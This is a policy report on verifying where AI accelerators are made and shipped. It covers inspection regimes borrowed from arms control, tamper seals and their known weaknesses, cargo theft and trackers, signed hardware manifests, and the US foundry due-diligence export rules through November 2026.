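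The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access, which means negotiating limits on what inspectors may see while still letting them determine whether a plant complies. At the more sensitive commercial plants, the OPCW and the host government normally sign a facility agreement after the first inspection. It records which areas inspectors may visit, which documents they may read, how they take samples and how they handle confidential information, so the company doesn't have to renegotiate access at every inspection.

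The strictest inspections are challenge inspections, which any member state can request at almost any site in another member state. The Convention's annex on verification allows the host to protect itself by removing papers from offices, covering equipment and displays, and logging off computers. The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all, and in exceptional cases can admit only some members of the team.

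A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. A company that won't reveal the temperature in a reactor might show that the vessel lacks the lining a nerve agent would require, or let the inspectors compare its purchases with its sales. Whether the substitute is good enough is a matter of judgement. The inspectors report what the host refused, and the member states decide what the refusal implies.

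Samples could give away a company's process because they contain its catalysts and by-products. Plant staff therefore normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and both can keep a portion. The OPCW can also set its instruments to show inspectors only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, but this would not reveal a weapons agent missing from the library. The Convention's schedules did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, so a search limited to the scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products could have missed them.

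Under a separate Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW classifies the information and restricts it to staff who need it. Its employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. An employee who breaks the agreement can lose their job and possibly their legal immunity, but these penalties would probably not compensate a company whose process has reached a competitor.

The challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest verification tool, is untested because no state is known to have requested one. US law also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate made it a condition of ratification that no samples leave the country. Other governments could reasonably ask why they should accept stricter inspections than the United States does.

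### What each protection costs

Inspectors in all these schemes accepted some loss of certainty in return for access. The table lists what each protection hides and what inspectors can't rule out as a result.

| Protection | What it hides | What it costs the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Counting outside the plant | Everything inside the fence | Can't see production that stays inside, or items that left before the count began |
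| Agreed routes | Rooms and machines off the route | Can't rule out changes anywhere else |
| Shrouding | The shape or settings of one object | Has to accept the owner's proof of what is under the cover |
| Escorts | Whatever a detour or a chance conversation would reveal | Loses time, and sees staff only when they are on their guard |
| Yes-or-no instruments | All data except the answer | Misses anything the instrument was not set to find |
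| Inspectors' duty of confidentiality | Findings, from competitors and the public | Can't let outsiders check the conclusion |
| Data kept on site under joint seal | Records, from copying and later analysis | Can't easily compare them with records from other plants, and may lose access in a dispute |

A duty of confidentiality offers limited protection when the inspector works for a rival government. The INF protocol barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without the permission of "the inspecting Party", which was their own government. This kept secrets from the public, but American inspectors could tell Washington everything they saw at Votkinsk. The Soviet Union therefore had to protect itself by controlling what they could see.

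An international inspectorate reduces the risk that inspections will be used for spying, but does not eliminate it. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to listen in on Iraqi communications. Host countries have since had reason to ask who else might receive an inspection team's data.

### Which protections suit a fab

A fab's main secrets are its recipes, yields, equipment layout and customers' designs. Some protections from the older regimes would suit a fab well, but others worked only because a missile is large or because uranium can be weighed and measured.

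Counting shipments from outside the fence is the least suitable method for a chip plant. Votkinsk had one railway line and one road out, and inspectors could ignore any vehicle too short to carry an SS-20 missile. A box of 25 finished wafers weighs a few kilograms and holds 1,500 accelerator dies, at 60 per wafer, so no useful size limit would catch it. Inspectors would have to examine every parcel and probably every rucksack, at a plant with thousands of employees. It would be easier to watch a few points inside the plant, such as where blank wafers enter the production line and where finished ones leave it.

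The older regimes could also rely on physical signatures. Inspectors could measure the length of a missile stage, detect uranium-235 by the known energy of its gamma rays, and use an instrument to recognise a nerve agent's molecular structure. A finished die doesn't emit anything that identifies it as an accelerator. Its distinguishing feature is the pattern of its circuits, which the designer wants to keep secret.

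A coarse imager like the one used under the INF Treaty might still help. Even if its images were too blurred to show any circuit, it could measure and count the dies on a wafer. That would easily distinguish a wafer of very large accelerator dies from one of much smaller phone chips. But a designer can divide an accelerator into several smaller dies and join them during packaging, as AMD already does. At that resolution, those dies may look much like parts of an ordinary server processor. The inspector would then need a sharper image, and the two sides would have to argue over how much of the chip's layout it should show, as they did over the missile at Votkinsk.

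Material accounting carries over only partly to chip fabs. The number of wafers should balance, but an inspector can't tell how many good dies to expect without knowing the yield. Yield varies, so wafers that produce 40 good dies each one week may produce 45 the next. The fab also regards its yield as one of its most valuable secrets, so the inspector may not be allowed to know it.

Fabs could easily adopt restricted routes, escorts and shrouding. Smart-card auditors already accept the first two, and a fab could cover the screens that show recipes and the labels that name customers. But a walk through a modern fab reveals little even without these restrictions. An inspector in a cascade hall can see how the pipes run, whereas wafers in a fab travel in closed boxes between closed machines that look the same whatever they are printing. The fab could therefore grant generous visual access at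 little risk, and the inspector shouldn't count it as much of a concession.

The useful evidence is mostly in records of which mask and recipe the machines used on each lot, so the methods used to inspect chemical plants look more promising. A facility agreement could specify which records inspectors may read. Inspectors could pick lots at random and see the full history of only those lots. The fab could keep the complete log on site, in a store that opens only with both sides present, so that inspectors can return to it if a later shipment looks wrong. A seal would show whether anyone had opened the store, but not whether the log was accurate when it was stored, so inspectors would still have to compare some entries with wafers they had picked themselves.

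The rule about alternative proof would be just as useful. A fab that refuses to reveal a customer's layout could offer a match test at a jointly supervised laboratory instead. If it refuses to open a room, it might show that the room has no wafer delivery system, or let inspectors seal the door until the next visit. The facility agreement should name acceptable substitutes for the most likely refusals, because a fab that can choose its own during an inspection will pick the least revealing one.

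It is uncertain whether governments would accept any of this. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable obstacles to checking AI hardware would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. He admits that states currently give AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons and so are less likely to accept expensive inspections. In his cases, each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, which suggests starting small. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the long-range missiles that mattered more to them.

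## Seals and secured transport

Inspectors can't accompany every box of chips from the fab to the data centre. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how some chip companies used to try this, with employees who watched a production run at the fab, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This is expensive, and it becomes unmanageable when a product combines dies from several suppliers. The usual substitute is to seal the boxes, record their contents and have the recipient check both.

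### From the loading dock to the data centre

An illustrative consignment has 100 wafers with 60 accelerator dies each. The fab's electrical test finds 4,200 good dies and 1,800 bad ones. The packager loses another 200 good dies to breakage, and the server maker puts eight accelerators in each server.

| Handover | The sender records | The sender seals | The recipient checks the seals, then reconciles |
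|---|---|---|---|
| Fab to packager | Wafer numbers and the test result for each die | Wafer boxes and truck doors | 100 wafers with 4,200 good dies and 1,800 rejects |
| Packager to server maker | Accelerator serial numbers and destroyed dies | Cartons and truck doors | 4,000 accelerators, with 2,000 dies destroyed |
| Server maker to data centre | Server serial numbers and the parts in each server | Server cases and crates | 495 servers with 3,960 accelerators, and 40 accelerators still at the server maker |

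The first handover is the hardest to reconcile. Each wafer has a number, but after the packager cuts it up, a loose die may have no readable identity until the test house writes one into it. Until then, the verifier can only compare totals. Afterward, the server maker can check each accelerator against a list and spot a substitute even if the total is right.

Seals protect a shipment only in transit. The packager has to break them to do its work, and an employee could then steal dies from a box that had arrived intact. The Common Criteria's separate requirement for delivery to the customer has the same limit.

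### What a seal does

A seal needs an identity that is hard to copy, and it is useful only if somebody inspects it. A serial-number sticker is not a seal, because people can move it to another server. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes an alleged smuggling scheme in which the conspirators used a hair dryer to remove stickers from real servers, then put them on dummies.

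The IAEA has used the same basic metal seal since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small Device, Big Effect* describes how it works. The inspector threads a wire around the item and into a coin-sized device, then snaps the device's copper cap onto its base to trap the ends of the wire. The IAEA records the unique markings on the seal's inner surfaces before issuing it. At the next inspection, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the seal off and takes it to headquarters, where staff compare the markings with the record. The agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals, which have no electronics, in 2021.

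Inspectors can wait for headquarters to check the seal on a cask of uranium that will stay in storage for years. Data centre staff want to switch on a new server within days, so they need its seal checked on delivery. Fibre-optic seals can be checked on site. Closing the seal cuts some of the strands in a loop of optical fibre, and light passing through the remaining strands makes a distinctive pattern. The inspector photographs this pattern and can compare it with a new photograph on delivery. Electronic seals monitor the loop continuously and record when it was broken, but they cost more and need maintenance.

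The IAEA has also developed a seal that inspectors can verify in the field, to replace the metal seal. It says inspectors use software and reference photographs to do this, and that the system automatically logs who attached and checked each seal, where and when. The IAEA planned to use the new seal more widely from 2023.

White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, give two reasons for replacing seals regularly. Leaving a seal in place longer gives an adversary more time to plan an attack on it, and keeping a design in service longer gives anyone who has found a weakness more time to exploit it. Their prototype turns black when air gets inside. Of the 83 they assembled, one changed colour without any tampering and four more changed when the researchers inserted the wire. The rest slowly darkened, and after three or four months some were dark enough for an inspector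 to suspect tampering. A shipper who got false alarms at that rate would soon start ignoring them.

Having inspectors handle every seal can take up a lot of their time. Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, for example, would need seals on transport casks roughly every day for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, current IAEA practice lets a plant's operator either attach seals or remove them, but not both. A chip agreement could copy this rule by letting the fab seal its own boxes if an inspector opened them at the packager.

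The number of seals depends heavily on where the verifier puts them. DIGITIMES forecast 26 million high-end accelerators for 2027. If each used one die and each wafer yielded 40 good ones, the wafers would fill 26,000 boxes, not far above the number of seals the IAEA checks in a year. Sealing every eight-accelerator server would take 3.25 million seals.

### The Los Alamos tests

The best-known tests of seals come from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, both US national laboratories. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported on 244 designs, from simple mechanical seals to expensive electronic ones. The team defeated all of them, opening each seal and then closing or replacing it without detection.

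| Fastest attack on each seal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise it | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

These times are for one well-practised person using low-tech methods, and learning to do an attack well often took much longer than thinking of it. More expensive seals were almost no better, with each extra dollar adding about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat them. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, add that 19% of the designs had a role in nuclear safeguards.

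The evidence that the attacks would have fooled inspectors varies in strength. The team developed 393 attacks on the 244 seals. It confirmed 7% of them in blind or double-blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% in less formal tests. For 22%, the team demonstrated the attack and the users agreed that it would work. For 30%, a briefing was enough to convince them. The remaining 34% rest on the team's own judgement. So inspectors had to look for tampering in only about 55 cases. The users' agreement is still some evidence, since few security managers want to hear that their seals don't work.

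Johnston counted a seal as defeated if an attack reliably fooled the inspection procedure that its users followed or, where there wasn't one, the manufacturer's recommended procedure or a typical one. A more careful inspection might therefore have caught the same attack. Simple, cheap countermeasures existed for 60% of the attacks, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seal. Johnston also wants inspectors to train with samples of attacked seals. Experience alone may not be enough, since in another test 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than guessing when asked which packaged products a college student had tampered with.

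*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) reports that users react badly to such findings. Some vehemently deny them, while others conclude that seals are useless and stop using them, which Johnston considers worse. He is, however, describing his own critics. The IAEA, a major user, has called its metal seal "low cost, secure and reliable" while asking for ideas for a better one, and it was also one of the Argonne team's sponsors. A user could fairly reply that an attacker at a nuclear plant must also get past guards and cameras before spending those 43 seconds at the container. That defence is weaker for freight, because a driver may be alone with the load for hours.

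Even an unreliable seal can deter someone who has to open many boxes. If the recipient notices 10% of resealed boxes, an attacker who opens 20 has an 88% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9²⁰), while one who needs only one box has a 10% chance. This assumes that the recipient's mistakes are independent. If the recipient's inspection procedure can never detect the attacker's method, opening more boxes adds no risk.

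Johnston's team proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores secret information showing that nobody has opened it and erases that information when someone does. An attacker who never knew the secret can't restore it. An ordinary seal, by contrast, has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide the sign or fit a fresh counterfeit. The team built about 20 prototypes but acknowledged problems with batteries, the handling of secret keys and possible false alarms.

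### Freight security and theft

Commercial freight standards mostly address theft. ISO 17712, the international standard for mechanical seals on freight containers, grades them mainly by how much force they withstand. The strongest grade includes steel bolts that a thief needs heavy cutters to remove, but such bolts may still be easy to copy. Johnston calls a device that is both lock and seal a compromise, neither the best lock nor the best seal for a job.

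The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA), an industry body, publishes security requirements for warehouses and trucking companies. Auditors check measures such as alarms, cameras, locked trailers and staff vetting, and companies that pass can show customers a certificate. Certification should make a load less likely to disappear, but it gives the customer little reason to believe that nobody has opened a server and closed it again.

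Theft became a serious problem for AI hardware in 2026. In the second quarter, cargo thefts in the United States and Canada fell 26% from a year earlier, but losses rose from $135.7 million to $304.6 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* (2026). Export controls make the hardware unusually profitable to steal. An Nvidia DGX B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States and more than $1.1 million on China's black market. Shipments worth several million dollars still routinely travel as ordinary freight with no special security.

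Escorts haven't always prevented theft. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* describes a $13 million load of server equipment bound for Georgia, whose escort included off-duty police officers. A car hit the escort vehicle, and the truck drove on and disappeared. In two similar thefts in California, investigators believe the truck drivers were involved. A seal can't prevent this kind of theft, because the driver can take the whole trailer.

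Theft leaves a verifier unable to account for some accelerators even when every company is honest. A company that wanted undeclared accelerators could also stage a theft, so an agreement would need a rule for reported losses. At a minimum, the owner should have to report the missing serial numbers immediately, so that others can recognise the chips if they turn up.

### Trackers in the packaging

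American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which relays a Reuters investigation, cites two people with direct knowledge of the tactic and five others in the server supply chain who knew of it. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

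The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is typically involved in tracking shipments, sometimes with the FBI or Homeland Security. Dell said it knew of no government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia said it doesn't install secret trackers in its products. Neither statement rules out someone else adding trackers along the way.

The trackers help to build criminal cases. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) notes that authorities use them only in selected shipments under investigation, so a verifier can't use them to find out where a year's production went. Resellers have also learned to look for them, and one person had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers. If a buyer unpacks the servers and sends them abroad, which export checks after delivery try to prevent, a tracker in the packaging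 stays in the warehouse.

Commercial trackers can also report false positions. In 2026, a load of server rack components worth about $10 million disappeared on its way from California to Texas while an app was tracking it. Investigators found that someone had apparently falsified the load's coordinates.

Johnston and Warner suggest that, instead of sending an alarm when something goes wrong, a tracker should occasionally send an "all OK" code that only the verifier can predict. The verifier would treat a missing code as a sign of trouble, so a thief couldn't avoid detection by blocking the signal or imitating the tracker. A thief might still succeed by feeding false satellite signals to the genuine tracker, which would then report a false position along with the correct code.

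### Interception by a state

In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 NSA document that Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes how the agency diverted servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to foreign customers. Staff opened the packages, installed surveillance implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on.

A state that buys accelerators from a rival, or lets a rival's inspectors bring equipment into its data centres, has good reason to worry about tampering in transit as well as at the factory. Counting the boxes would not reveal tampering if nothing was missing. Freight certification would also be of little use, because it is designed to protect loads from criminals, and a government can lawfully stop a parcel. Customs officers open sealed freight for ordinary reasons and then put their own seals on it, so a broken seal can be explained innocently and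 a delay of a few days is unremarkable.

### A signed list of parts

Some computer makers now send an electronic record that the buyer can compare with the machine when it arrives. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues tested several versions for NIST with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and the drive maker Seagate (*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, 2022).

Dell's version for servers starts after assembly, when software lists the parts in the machine. A controller built into the server creates a secret key and uses it to sign a request for a certificate. Dell then signs a certificate that binds the list to that controller. On arrival, the buyer's software checks Dell's signature and tests whether the controller still holds the key. Once both checks pass, the software lists the parts again and reports any differences. It can do all this offline, which suits a secure site.

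Intel's Transparent Supply Chain works similarly, but the computer's manufacturer sends the factory data to Intel, which signs it. The buyer downloads the record using the machine's serial number. The certificate refers to the machine's Trusted Platform Module, a security chip with its own cryptographic identity, so a thief can't simply attach a good record to a different computer.

If a server leaves the factory with memory module 1047 and someone in a warehouse replaces it with module 2291, the arrival scan won't match the factory record, so the check will fail. The buyer would also notice if the module were missing.

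An intruder could leave every part in place and solder a tiny circuit to a data line on the main board. The server would still pass, because the circuit doesn't respond when the software checks what is installed, the listed parts all have the right numbers, and Dell's signature is valid. An implant placed inside a chip before the factory makes its list would pass for the same reason. NIST's project expressly excluded protections that the customer can't verify electronically.

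A replacement part could also be programmed to report the serial number of the original. To prevent this, each Seagate drive uses its own private key to sign a fresh challenge from the server, so copying the serial number isn't enough. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators also carry a digital certificate installed during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The certificate could support a similar check on arrival. Buyers of AI servers should make sure the check covers the accelerators. Intel says its factory record includes add-in cards, but NIST's list of the parts that Intel's tool scans doesn't include accelerators.

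The chipmaker Infineon uses a factory key to protect individual chips. A customer has to obtain a certificate online before taking control of a chip's security, and can then check the chip's memory for anything that shouldn't be there. Infineon had considered having a subcontractor do the final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms, but this would have added $3 to a $2 microcontroller. The cost of a secure room could be justified much more easily for an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars.

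NIST's tests were fairly undemanding. To simulate a swapped part, the team gave Intel's software the record for a different computer, and in another test it changed the hardware of a virtual machine. The software detected the discrepancy in both tests, but nobody exchanged a physical part, and Diamond and colleagues state that the work was not a red-team exercise. The team did remove the cover of an HP laptop, which locked itself. A similar sensor in a server might detect an intruder who opened it to alter the circuitry, unless the intruder knew how to bypass the sensor.

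Repairs create another problem, because a server with a replaced module no longer matches its record and somebody has to sign an update. Under the industry standard that NIST used, the machine's owner generally signs it. That is convenient for a company that trusts its own technicians, but a verifier who suspects the owner can't accept it, because the owner could swap a part and then approve the change. Dell's procedure is better for such a verifier, since Dell's technicians record the repair and Dell signs the new list.

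To look for parts that don't report themselves, the verifier has to open some servers and compare the boards with reference photographs. As with chips, a random sample of 29 would probably be enough for a 95% chance of finding an implant if a tenth of the servers had one. If a rival had altered only one of the 495 servers in the earlier consignment, the verifier would have to open about 470 for the same chance of finding it.

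## The Huawei dies made at TSMC and the US foundry rules

An honest fab can supply the wrong customer if someone lies about who the chips are for. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made processor dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, that turned out to be for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator. US export rules barred Huawei from ordering the dies itself. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a letter from John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, who calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and puts the number of dies in the "millions".

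Even an order of two million dies would take 50,000 wafers, or 2,000 full boxes, at the 40 good dies per wafer used in the earlier examples. TSMC did not have to lose track of any boxes for Huawei to get the dies.

### Why the plant's own controls didn't help

Good controls inside a plant don't reveal that a customer is ordering for another company. TSMC could have printed Sophgo's dies with the right masks and recipes, counted every one and delivered them in sealed boxes to the address on the order. A Common Criteria auditor would have seen a well-run production line. A laboratory that compared the dies with the layout file would have found a match, because the file comes from the customer. A laboratory could also have compared Sophgo's dies with the one inside a Huawei accelerator, but only after Huawei had built the accelerator.

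US export rules applied to TSMC because they cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Since October 2022 these rules have required a licence to send chips above a certain performance to China. In 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, told fabs to treat it as a warning sign if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. Such a product probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed about its performance.

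The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors also exceed the performance limit, and the warning sign didn't help fabs identify them. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. A fab that ships bare dies also never sees the HBM.

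A fab that did its own packaging could still be unable to tell how well a chip performs. Its contract might forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, a restriction that protects honest customers' designs but also protects a customer who is lying. The bureau added that it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from that file anyway.

### The January 2025 rule

In January 2025 the bureau published what became known as the foundry due diligence rule. It had concluded that controls would work better if they relied on facts that someone in the supply chain could verify. The fab always knows which process it used, and it can work out with the packager how many transistors the finished product contains. That month the bureau also added 14 companies in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

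The rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring fabs and packagers to presume that any logic chip they export is a controlled AI chip if it was made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. They need a US licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world, unless a party that the bureau accepts attests that the chip is below the limits. Law firms' summaries, including ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), describe three ways to overcome the presumption.

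| Who attests | Condition | What they attest |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | The bureau has approved the designer, or it meets the criteria for an authorized designer | The chip's computing performance, and its performance relative to its size, are below the controlled levels |
| The fab | It packages the die itself, outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit |
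| The packager | It is on the bureau's list of approved OSATs | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* gives the limit as 30 billion transistors and treats the absence of HBM as part of the test. The count covers the whole package, so a customer can't get under the limit by splitting a large chip into smaller dies.

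The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as well as Boeing and Tesla. Others can apply to a committee drawn from several government agencies, which considers their record on export controls, their relationships with other companies and their ability to prevent diversion. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulation, shows that applicants must give every name under which they do business and a full street address rather than a post office box. This should make it slightly harder for shell companies to apply.

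Authorized designer status is weaker and doesn't require approval. These designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on either of two US lists, which consist largely of members of international export-control regimes. They can't be located in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or have a parent company there. They must also agree to give the fab information about themselves, which the fab passes on to the bureau.

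This status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to hold it, and it would have expired 180 days after the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026. A designer that applied on that day would keep the status until late June 2027. The bureau expected the extra time to produce about 20 more approved designers.

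The bureau initially approved 24 packaging companies, including Amkor and ASE. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are also on the list because they package chips as well as make them. The bureau chose companies outside the embargoed countries that already handled advanced logic chips, then vetted each one using public and government information. Companies with headquarters or a parent in an embargoed country can't join either list, because the bureau thought they might come under heavy pressure to give fabs false information.

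Fabs have to send the bureau quarterly reports with the names and quantities of the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. They also fill in a vetting form about each designer, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether someone seems to be paying too much. If a fab answers "yes" to a question and can't resolve the concern, it has to investigate before it continues. The bureau gave this work to the fabs because only a few can make such chips, while many more companies design and package them.

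The reports look a little like the production registry that some writers on AI governance have proposed, but they leave out the largest customers. A fab doesn't have to report on designers the bureau has approved, so Nvidia's accelerators aren't included. The bureau could impose reporting on approved companies if it had concerns about them.

A genuine accelerator is a controlled chip, so it can't pass any of the three tests. The bureau offers a licence exception for manufacturing so that production can continue. It lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, if an approved or authorized designer designed the chips. Nvidia's dies can therefore move between factories without a separate licence for each shipment.

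### One order through the rule

Suppose a company in Singapore orders 1,000 wafers from TSMC on a 7-nanometre process. It says the die is a video processor with 20 billion transistors. In fact, it plans to put two of these dies in one package with HBM and sell the package to a Chinese AI company.

Because 7 nanometres is more advanced than 16, TSMC must presume that the die is controlled. Under the older guidance, its 20 billion transistors would not have raised concern. The designer offers a datasheet showing modest performance, but this doesn't rebut the presumption. The designer isn't approved, and it can't be authorized because Singapore isn't on the qualifying lists.

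The designer then asks TSMC to ship the bare wafers to a small packager in Malaysia that isn't on the approved list. Nobody involved can give an attestation that the bureau accepts, so TSMC has to apply for a licence or refuse the shipment. If it applies, US officials can ask who owns the designer and who will buy the chips.

If the designer switches to Amkor, an approved packager, Amkor will see two dies and the memory going into each package. The total is 40 billion transistors, so the presumption stands. An honest designer who wanted one die per package and no HBM would pass the test, and TSMC could ship without a licence.

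The test is fairly crude, since a chip with 29 billion transistors devoted to matrix arithmetic may be more useful for AI than a phone processor with twice as many. The bureau accepted some inaccuracy because a packager can check the transistor count without understanding the design.

The attestation also describes a type of chip and doesn't account for every die, so Amkor's statement would still be true if some dies disappeared from its packaging line.

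### Doubts about whether the rule applied

The foundry rule set out how fabs were to classify a chip, but the requirement to get a licence for every country was tied to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau had issued at almost the same time. That rule divided the world into tiers for the export of AI chips. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

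The foundry rule's presumption was still in the regulations, although some press reports, including Tom's Hardware's account of Moolenaar's letter, have treated the announcement as the end of the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the announcement as covering the AI Diffusion Rule and says it was unclear which related provisions remained valid. A fab couldn't be sure whether it needed a licence to send a presumed AI chip to an unapproved designer outside China.

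A repeat of the Sophgo order would probably have needed a licence throughout this period, because Sophgo is in China and the older rules on exports to China did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule. A front company in a third country was a better way to exploit the confusion.

The bureau continued to treat the foundry rule as law. It would have had little reason to extend the deadline for designers in April 2026 otherwise. In May it issued guidance on enforcing the licence requirements for companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that the guidance covered products containing controlled AI chips as well as the chips themselves. But a front company hides its Chinese owner, so a fab still needed to know how to treat an unapproved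 designer with no visible link to China.

In an August 2026 letter to the government, Moolenaar said that foundries had generally complied since the rule took effect, which suggests that the ambiguity did less damage than it might have. He wanted the bureau to resolve it, either by issuing guidance confirming that fabs still needed licences worldwide or by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule and writing the requirement for fabs and packagers into another part of the regulations.

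### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Most of it concerns risky destinations and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the general worldwide licence requirement.

Fabs and packagers still face their own worldwide requirement. It covers certain AI chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The requirement is close to Moolenaar's second suggestion and removes most of the doubt about designers in third countries.

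The presumption about advanced chips remains, but designers in places where AI chips need a licence now have fewer ways to overcome it. These places include China and, under the new rule, Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects only designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the location of the parent company's headquarters can also matter. These designers could never rely on their own datasheets, so the bureau must have narrowed the routes that use transistor counts by fabs and approved packagers.

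In the Singapore company example, an honest designer with a single 20-billion-transistor die could previously rely on Amkor's count. Now the designer may have to seek approval, or TSMC may need a licence to ship the designer's chips. The bureau says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip plants elsewhere. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described the change as a sharp reduction in the "fast track" through approved packagers, aimed at Chinese companies that order chips through shell companies in third countries.

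Other press accounts are less reliable about what the November rule changed. The presumption about chips at 16 nanometres and below dates from January 2025, but Tom's Hardware wrote that earlier controls had covered only high-performance AI chips and that the November rule extended them to everything at 16 nanometres and below. The bureau and Morrison Foerster describe a change that depends on where the designer or its parent is based, but the same article implied that every designer now needs papers from an approved designer.

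Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* presented the licence requirement for Chinese companies that order advanced chips from Samsung or TSMC as new. But the bureau's text describes a licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies as already in force. The main change for those companies is that it has become harder to show that a chip falls outside the controls.

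The rule also puts more emphasis on ownership. To comply with the data-centre controls, foreign fabs must investigate whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The bureau also says its existing rule on chips "for" a Chinese company has always covered purchases made on that company's behalf, even if another company's name is on the order. On that reading, a fab can't defend a sale to a front company simply because that company was based outside China. The bureau advises companies that have broken the rule to report themselves.

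The licence exception for manufacturing survived, so the supply of accelerators for approved designers can continue much as before.

### Paused shipments and objections

TSMC paused several shipments while it checked them against the new rule, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Tom's Hardware. The affected customers included chip designers from outside China. The Financial Times, cited by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that Samsung and TSMC had stopped some shipments to Chinese customers and were waiting for US licences.

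An unnamed source told Nikkei Asia that the rule reached beyond data centres to processors for smartphones and self-driving cars. The source expected it to delay chip developers around the world and cause serious trouble for start-ups in Asia. The complaint is reasonable for the 16-nanometre threshold, because that process is about ten years old and manufacturers use it for many ordinary products, including televisions. 이 reported similar worries in South Korea about Samsung's contract chipmaking and the country's packaging companies.

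The rules also affect designers in some friendly countries. Holland & Knight noted on 1 December that companies headquartered in Israel can't become authorized because Israel isn't on the qualifying country lists. They could expect immediate disruption unless they already had approval. An Israeli start-up with an ordinary chip and no Chinese connections may therefore face more paperwork than a Taiwanese company that the bureau has never examined.

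The government defends the rules mainly from experience. In 2025 the bureau described persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and said that the risk of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical". It knew that the wide presumption would catch harmless orders, so it created the lists of approved companies to let most of them through. Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as a way to close loopholes that China had been exploiting for years.

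Both sides have a point, and much depends on how quickly the bureau processes applications. A broad presumption does little harm if an honest designer can get approval in a few weeks, but it could ruin a small company that has paid for masks and then waits a year for its first chips. Delay is a real possibility, since the bureau said it extended the April deadline partly because it needed more time to process applications. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule, which is already in force.

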